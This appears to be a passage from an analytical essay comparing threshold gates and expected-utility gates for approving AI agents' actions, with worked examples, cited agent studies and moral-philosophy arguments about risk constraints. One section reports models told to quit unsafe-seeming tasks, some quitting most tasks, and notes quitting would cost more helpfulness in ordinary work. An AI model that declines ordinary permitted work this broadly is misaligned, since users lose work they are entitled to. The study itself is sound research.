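In the last test, the gates made decisions during 300 new ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-5.4 took over after a handoff. The gate with the full set of features handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%. The gate using the failure score handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for each handoff and step. The full gate scored 0.166 higher on average than the gate with the failure score, but only 0.03 higher than quitting at the first decision. Zhang and colleagues report no margin of error for the 0.03 difference. The gate with the failure score therefore did about 0.14 worse than quitting at once. They also say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better times.

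The full gate's benefit depends heavily on whether stepping in helps. The gate reduced regret by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks. On a set of arithmetic problems, where stepping in meant asking the same model to check its answer, it reduced regret by 0.029. On a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, the reduction was 0.019 and could have been due to chance. If a handoff always succeeds, the probability of failure is enough to decide whether to step in.

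### What this means for a floor and a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues tested a single failure score, and their utilities have no separate term for harm. Their argument still applies to the threshold rule, because *s* and *h* together are also a summary. The two are sufficient for the decision if the interaction term *k* is zero and the value of not acting is fixed, but they may not be if *k* isn't zero.

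The supplier payment shows how much value a gate can lose this way. Suppose that half of the payments at (0.8, 0.2) have no overlap between success and harm and are worth 0.6, while the other half have the largest possible overlap and are worth −0.2. A gate that can distinguish the two kinds approves only the first kind and gets 0.3 on average, while a gate that uses only *s* and *h* gets at most 0.2, by approving them all. More accurate estimates of *s* and *h* wouldn't recover the 0.1 difference, because both are already correct.

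Even when *s* and *h* are sufficient for the decision, the threshold rule can lose value, because a floor on *s* and a ceiling on *h* can't reproduce a sloping boundary between approved and rejected actions. Recalibrating *s* and *h* separately doesn't help if each adjustment keeps the estimates in the same order and the team then chooses new cut-offs, because the rule can still approve only the same rectangles of actions.

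Calibration matters if the team keeps its old cut-offs, because adjusting the probabilities may then change whether an action passes. It matters even more for the expected-utility rule, which multiplies the probabilities by utilities. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim about recalibration in the same way.

Even the probabilities of all four outcomes don't include the value of the alternative, which can vary from case to case. The replay method measures that value directly, but it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A team can use it on a copy of a database, but not on a real bank transfer.

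### When a penalty for harm didn't help

A result in *Look Before You Restore*, by a different team (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), seems to count against adding harm to a utility score. Its agent repairs images with several faults, such as haze and rain. Before the agent runs a tool, a model predicts how much the image will improve and how likely the tool is to help or do harm, meaning a measurable loss of image quality. The agent picks the tool with the highest score, which combines the predicted improvement with the probability of benefit.

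They then subtracted penalties for the predicted probabilities of harm and severe harm. In a test on 160 images with one tool run per image, the number of images with a harmful choice rose from 25 (15.6%) to 30 (18.8%). The increase could easily be chance, but the test gives no evidence that the penalties helped.

The likely reason they wouldn't is that the predicted improvement is an average that already includes the cases where the image gets worse, so a separate penalty for harm partly counts those cases twice. An expected-utility rule counts each outcome once. The probabilities of harm were also unreliable. Among the tools that the model rated safest, about 30% did harm, more than it had predicted. The result is therefore evidence against badly built utility scores, not evidence for thresholds. Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't bear on filtering by a threshold.

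Weighting by benefit did help in another test, where the agent could undo bad results and try up to four tools. The combined score led to harm on 14.4% of images, compared with 18.1% for a score based on predicted improvement alone.

The same team also compared cut-offs with a utility score when the agent could leave an image alone. One version left the image alone if the predicted harm was too high, and the other if the predicted improvement was too low. At matched harm rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the version with the harm cut-off achieved 0, 3.5 and 10.7 percentage points more of the possible improvement, but all three differences were within the margin of error. The two versions also used different prediction models.

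A third version subtracted a penalty for harm from the utility score and left the image alone if the result was negative. It achieved more than either cut-off at harm rates above about 25%, but none of the penalties tried produced the lower rates in the comparison. The other versions each used a single cut-off, so the comparison didn't test a floor and a ceiling together.

Setting the harm cut-off was difficult too. The team searched five separate groups of images for a cut-off that would keep the rate of harm below 25% with high confidence. In four groups, the cut-off on predicted harm was between 0.46 and 0.66, and in the fifth, no cut-off met that target. A user who set the cut-off at 0.25 would have had a much stricter gate than intended.

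### Agents that may quit

An agent can also act as its own gate. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. The models attempted 144 simulated tasks with unclear instructions. In one example, a user wants to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

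The instruction works like a very low limit on harm, stated in words instead of numbers. It doesn't mention how useful the action would be. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the safety score rose by 0.40 and the helpfulness score fell by 0.03.

| Model | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
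| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues take such results to mean that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The simulator was set to make trouble likely, so quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety didn't improve.

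For GPT-4o, the instruction raised the safety score by 0.97 points and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.31. A user who judges by a weighted sum of the two scores should accept that tradeoff unless they weight helpfulness more than about three times as heavily as safety.

But separate averages, like marginal probabilities, don't show how often a run was both safe and helpful.

The safety score also combines probability and severity into one number. A run gets 1 point whether mild harm is likely or severe harm is merely possible. A user with good backups might worry far more about one of these than the other, but can't tell from the score which one applies.

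### A direct comparison

None of these studies tests the threshold rule and the expected-utility rule on the same agent actions to see which decides better. The image-repair test comes closest, with the reservations above.

Researchers could make the comparison by combining the replay method with separate counts of success and harm, as in the office benchmark SABench. They would stop an agent in a simulated environment whenever it proposes an action, then run both the action and the alternative from the same state. The same action may end the same way every time there, so they would also have to vary whatever the gate can't see, such as whether a folder is still in use. The memory-gate tests do this by changing the simulated world after the agent stores its memories. Repeating the runs would give *s*, *h* and *q* for each action, along with the value of not acting.

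The people who want the work done would set the four utilities before seeing any results. Both rules would use the same estimates, and the researchers would choose the floor and ceiling that give the highest average utility on separate tasks. Otherwise the threshold rule might lose only because of bad cut-offs, which explain much of the ALFWorld gap. The researchers should also include an expected-utility gate that assumes success and harm are independent. If it did as well as the gate that uses an estimate of *q*, any advantage over the threshold rule would come from trading success against harm, not from estimating the overlap.

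The researchers would need thousands of runs for each action that rarely causes harm, or would have to pool similar actions. An action with a 1% chance of harm, for example, has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 runs. The researchers could also repeat the comparison with deliberately distorted probability estimates, because a rule that performs better with accurate probabilities may not do so with a real gate's estimates.

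## When is a threshold the better choice?

The expected-utility rule needs more inputs than the threshold rule, and critics can question each of them. They can also object that the rule lets a large benefit outweigh a harm.

### Values nobody can pin down

The office team's utilities for the clean-up were rough guesses, and the value of a harmful success may have been the hardest to settle. Call it *v* and keep the other three at +10, −2 and −40. With *s* = 0.8, *h* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, the clean-up is worth

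0.7 × 10 + 0.1*v* − 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8 + 0.1*v*.

The expected utility is zero at *v* = −28. A colleague who assigns a harmful success a utility of −20 would approve the clean-up, because its expected utility would be 0.8. One who assigns −30 would reject it, because its expected utility would be −0.2. Few people could say with confidence which value is right.

But the team doesn't need the exact number, only whether it is above or below −28. They can ask themselves whether they would prefer a guaranteed harmful success to a gamble with a 24% chance of harmless success and a 76% chance of harmful failure, which is worth −28. A mistake close to the flip point also matters little. If the true value is −30, approving the clean-up loses 0.2 on average.

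A ceiling on the probability of harm involves the same judgement. Suppose actions succeed 80% of the time and do half of their harm in successful runs. Given the team's other values, a ceiling of 0.25 is exactly right if a harmful success is worth −12.8, and a ceiling of 0.1 is right if it is worth −104. A team that lowers its ceiling from 0.25 to 0.1 as a precaution is therefore treating a harmful success as about eight times worse, probably without realising it.

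The threshold rule saves work when somebody has already made the judgement, for example in a contract that fixes a maximum error rate. It also saves work when every action the agent proposes is so far from the boundary that any plausible utilities for the four outcomes would give the same answer.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose harmless success is worth 1, harmless failure is worth 0 and any harm subtracts 100. An agent succeeds in 95% of runs. It does harm in 1% of runs, all of them successful. Its expected utility is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the team should reject it.

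The team doesn't know the 1% and has to estimate it from 500 test runs. It can expect about 5 harmful successes, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. At a loss of 100, that margin shifts the estimated expected utility by 0.9 in either direction, which is nearly the value of a success. About 12% of the time, the team will see two harmful successes or fewer and estimate an expected utility of at least +0.55. Reducing the shift to 0.1 would take about 38,000 runs.

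The estimate of *h* has the same error, because the agent here does harm only when it succeeds and the team counts the same runs. If the agent also failed and did harm in another 1% of runs, the margin of error on *h* would widen to about 1.2 percentage points.

The expected-utility rule multiplies any error in the estimated probability of harm by 100, while the threshold rule only checks whether the estimate is above or below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5%, the team would have to see more than 25 harms to reject the agent, which almost never happens when it expects 5. The threshold rule therefore approves the agent almost every time, but this is the wrong decision. It would also usually approve an agent with a 4% chance of harm, which would lose about 3 per action.

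If the floor on the probability of success is 0.8, a ceiling of about 0.8% on the probability of harm suits a loss of 100. The team then approves the agent after 4 harms or fewer and rejects it after 5 or more. If the team treats the 95% success rate as known, the expected-utility rule gives the same verdicts, because the estimated expected utility is +0.15 after 4 harms and −0.05 after 5. Both rules wrongly approve the agent about 44% of the time. The threshold rule's verdict was more stable before only because its ceiling was set without considering how bad the harm was.

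Test runs sometimes show no harm. Treating the harm rate as zero then gives the agent an expected utility of 0.95, which ignores the possible loss of 100. If every harm rate seemed equally likely before testing, the chance of harm after 500 harmless runs is 1 in 502, which lowers the expected utility by 0.2. A threshold is convenient here because testers can use it to calculate in advance how much evidence they need. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.8%, they need 373 runs without harm. They can also use the expected-utility rule to decide whether more testing is worthwhile, but they then need utilities, a cost for each run and a view of which harm rates are plausible.

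### Harms that no benefit should buy

Suppose an agent could win a contract by sending a customer's medical record to another company without permission. The action is certain to win the contract and has a 50% chance of causing a harm that subtracts 99 from the utility. The expected-utility rule rejects the action if the contract is worth 1 but approves it if the contract is worth 100, because 100 − 49.5 is positive. Under this rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite harm. A ceiling on *h* below 50% rejects the action however much the contract is worth.

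Many moral philosophers reject the trade as well. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* describes a family of views, usually called deontological, on which duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them. On these views, it is wrong to kill one person and use their organs to save five others. A duty like this is a *constraint*, which limits what one may do for the sake of a good result instead of counting as one more disadvantage to weigh against it.

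It is hard to say how a constraint works when harm is only possible. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and finds a problem with each:

- Forbid any action with some chance of violating the duty. Almost every action has some chance, so this forbids nearly everything, including driving to the shops for chocolate.
- Forbid only actions that are certain to violate it. Almost nothing is certain, so the duty never applies.
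- Forbid actions whose chance of violating it is above some threshold. Two actions can then each be permissible, whatever happens with the other, while doing both is forbidden.

The third answer is a ceiling on *h*, but a user can get a rejected job approved by splitting it. Keeping a running total would prevent this but create another problem, which Huemer illustrates with criminal trials. If each conviction has a 1% chance of being mistaken, a court that convicts 300 people has about a 95% chance of punishing at least one innocent person. A strict limit on the risk from all the court's work would force it to close.

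Another approach keeps the expected-utility formula and puts the duty into the utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, utilities don't have to measure how good an outcome is, and an outcome can include who acted and why. Lazar argues that a harm is worse if the person who caused it knew it was likely, because taking a bigger risk with someone shows them less respect. Suppose harm subtracts 9 when its chance was close to zero, rising steadily to 18 when its chance was 10%. If success is certain and worth 1, the highest acceptable chance of harm is 6.7%, compared with 11.1% if harm always subtracts 9. This makes the rule stricter about risky actions without a sudden cut-off.

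However, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite number, and an infinite number brings back Huemer's first answer. Lazar accepts expected utilities but denies that we must always maximise them. In his view, I may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two, and I may save my son instead of ten strangers, but I may not kill two people to save my son. No single scale gives all three verdicts, so he concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength, one for justifying an action and one for requiring it.

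Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, denies that duties depend on a probability multiplied by a value. He imagines a truck driver who could take a shortcut across farmland where children often play. Crossing to sell wheat sooner is wrong, but crossing may be required if the truck carries famine relief and the children are almost certainly elsewhere because of the harvest. Tenenbaum thinks probability matters here because it changes what kind of act the driver performs. He also rejects thresholds that vary with the seriousness of the duty, so his argument doesn't support a ceiling on harm either.

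A ceiling on the probability of harm is a crude constraint. It blocks any action whose chance of harm exceeds *C*, however large the benefit, which a team may reasonably want when the harm is a leak of medical records. Below *C*, it doesn't account for whether the benefit is important enough to justify the risk.

### Harm compared with what would have happened anyway

All the calculations so far assign values to what happens. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that it also matters what would have happened otherwise. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it.

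They define harm by comparing each person's outcome with the one that person would have had under a default action, such as no treatment. If the action leaves the person worse off, the harm is the drop in utility. If it leaves them better off, the benefit is the gain. On average,

EU(action) − EU(default) = expected benefit − expected harm.

With survival worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Their expected utilities are equal because benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues propose giving harm extra weight by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

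#### The dosing experiment

One test of the idea used a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole that earlier researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in a patient's symptoms, and harm meant doing worse than on no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

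The harm figures depend on a model's assumptions about how each patient would have responded to the other dose, because nobody can observe the same patient on two doses at once.

#### Why not put it in the utilities?

A team could instead give a lower utility to a death after treatment 2 than to a death after treatment 1. That would work until conditions changed. If treatment 2 became harmless and treatment 1 began to kill patients, the penalty would favour the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the outcome probabilities. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and has at least as high an expected utility. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

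Other statisticians object to the whole approach. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this kind of reasoning "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm in practice. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that the approach can rank options in a circle. In its invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better result than going untreated, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better result than strong ones. Yet going untreated gives at least two-thirds of patients a better result than weak antibiotics. Average utility is the same for all three options.

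Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that such preferences are consistent if they range over everything that could have happened, not only what did. The circle appears when the point of comparison changes from one pair of options to the next. A gate for an agent can avoid the circle by always comparing with not acting. With no treatment as the fixed baseline, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and weak ones harm at least two-thirds, so the order is clear. The choice of baseline still matters because, as *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) notes, whether an event counts as harm depends heavily on the utility function and the default.

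Measurement is the bigger obstacle. The server in the earlier example has a 30% chance of an outage if unpatched and a 12% chance if patched. Given only those figures, the share of cases in which the patch causes an outage that wouldn't otherwise have happened could be anything from 0 to 12%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the formula for these limits and explains that a randomised trial can't narrow them, because it never shows both results for the same case. With agents, unlike patients, researchers can use the replay method in a simulated environment to see whether an action made things worse than not acting.

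This objection doesn't favour the threshold rule as it stands. If harm means death, both invented treatments have *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.2, so any choice of floor and ceiling gives the same decision for both. A team that cares about the difference can redefine *h* as the chance of leaving someone worse off than not acting would have. A ceiling of 5% then allows treatment 1 and blocks treatment 2. But an expected-utility rule with the extra weight λ can also make this distinction.

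### Limits that outsiders can check

A floor on the probability of success and a ceiling on the probability of harm fit on one line of a policy, and an auditor can compare them with a log of what the agent did. If 1,000 approved actions each had an independent chance of harm of at most 1%, the probability of 18 or more harms would be less than 2%. An auditor who finds 30 therefore has good evidence that the estimates were too low. The auditor can't use a log to determine whether a harmful success should have been valued at −30 instead of −20. The expected-utility rule also gives a team more numbers to adjust if it wants a particular answer.

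But a team can publish its utilities too. Puhan, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment*, argue that without explicit weights nobody can verify how a medical regulator balanced benefits against harms. They describe a method for deciding who should take tamoxifen, a drug that prevents breast cancer but raises the risk of strokes and some other diseases. The method gives life-threatening events a weight of 1, severe events 0.5 and other events 0. For a 45-year-old woman with a uterus and a 4% risk of invasive breast cancer over five years, the calculation shows a net benefit equivalent to preventing 196 life-threatening events per 10,000 women. Because the weights are published, a reader who would give severe events a weight of 0.8 can redo the calculation.

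Puhan and colleagues found 16 methods of weighing benefits against harms. None used the joint distribution of benefits and harms, and only four measured the uncertainty of the combined score. Their review is from 2012, but it suggests that full expected-utility calculations are rarer in practice than in theory. Limits on probabilities have an advantage for outside oversight, because overseers can use later events to show that the estimates were wrong. Published utilities are better for showing what the team cared about.

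### A ceiling followed by an expected-utility test

A team can combine the rules, as some drug trials and the memory gate do, by keeping the ceiling on *h* and replacing the floor on *s* with an expected-utility test. Suppose harm subtracts 9 again, so that EU = *s* − 9*h*, and the floor and ceiling are 0.8 and 0.1. The combined rule rejects any action with *h* above 0.1 and approves the rest only if *s* − 9*h* is at least the expected utility of not acting, even if *s* is below 0.8.

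| Action (*s*, *h*) | EU | Threshold rule | Expected-utility rule | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | −0.1 | approves | rejects | rejects |
| (0.75, 0.01) | +0.66 | rejects | approves | approves |
| (1, 0.105) | +0.055 | rejects | approves | rejects |

Like the memory gate, the hybrid removes every misapproval if its estimates and utilities are right. It also removes the misrejections caused by the floor, but keeps those caused by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.1, these cover about 1% of the worthwhile area in the square of *s* and *h*. With a ceiling of 0.05, they cover about 30%, and the best of the wrongly rejected actions are worth almost 0.55.

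#### Is the ceiling good insurance?

If the utilities are exactly right, the ceiling can only reject good actions, so the case for it depends on whether it protects against mistakes in the utilities. Suppose the team believes that harm subtracts 9 when it really subtracts 99. The expected-utility rule alone would approve a certain success with a 1-in-9 chance of harm, whose true expected utility is 1 − 11 = −10. With a ceiling of 0.05, the worst action that passes has a 0.45 chance of success and a 0.05 chance of harm, and its true expected utility is −4.5. In general, a ceiling of *C* limits the damage from underestimating a harm to *C* times the underestimate.

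That protection adds little for a team that can put probabilities on how bad the harm would be, and such a team is better off including its doubt in the utilities. If there is a 10% chance that harm subtracts 99 and a 90% chance that it subtracts 9, harm subtracts 18 on average. The expected-utility rule then never accepts a chance of harm above 5.6%, so a ceiling of 5% adds almost no protection.

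The ceiling is easier to protect from errors that nobody has described or that someone has a reason to introduce. A user in a hurry might claim that a task is worth 50 instead of 1. The expected-utility rule would then approve an action with an 80% chance of success even if it were certain to do harm, since 0.8 × 50 − 9 is positive. The ceiling would still block the action because it doesn't depend on the claimed benefit. Honest mistakes cause a similar problem when the expected-utility rule screens many proposals, because those with overestimated benefits are more likely to pass.

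Even with a ceiling, a bad action may pass both checks if the estimate of *h* is too low. An action with a 0.001 probability of causing a loss of 10,000 also passes any ordinary ceiling, although the expected loss from that harm is 10. A team worried about such harms needs a lower ceiling for the actions that could cause them. The hybrid also keeps the abrupt change at the ceiling, so a free test can still lower the hybrid's expected utility.

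#### When the overlap is unknown

The hybrid's second test needs *q*. If the team doesn't have it, the team can use the worst possible overlap for the action, which is the largest if *k* is negative and the smallest if *k* is positive.

For the supplier payment, *k* is −4, so the team assumes that every wrong payee gets the money. The hybrid rejects the payment at (0.8, 0.2). At (0.95, 0.18), the payment is worth 0.95 − 0.18 − 4 × 0.18 = 0.05, and the hybrid approves it if the ceiling is 0.25. A threshold rule with a floor of 0.75 would need a ceiling of 0.15 to exclude every losing payment, so it would reject this one. The hybrid can be more lenient because it applies the worst overlap to each action's own probabilities rather than to the corner of the approved region.

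For the database move, *k* is 4.5, so the team assumes as little overlap as possible. The hybrid rejects the move at (0.8, 0.2) as well. At (0.95, 0.2) the two probabilities add to 1.15, so success and harm must occur together at least 15% of the time. The move is then worth at least 0.95 − 1 + 4.5 × 0.15 = 0.625, and the team can approve it without knowing more about *q*.
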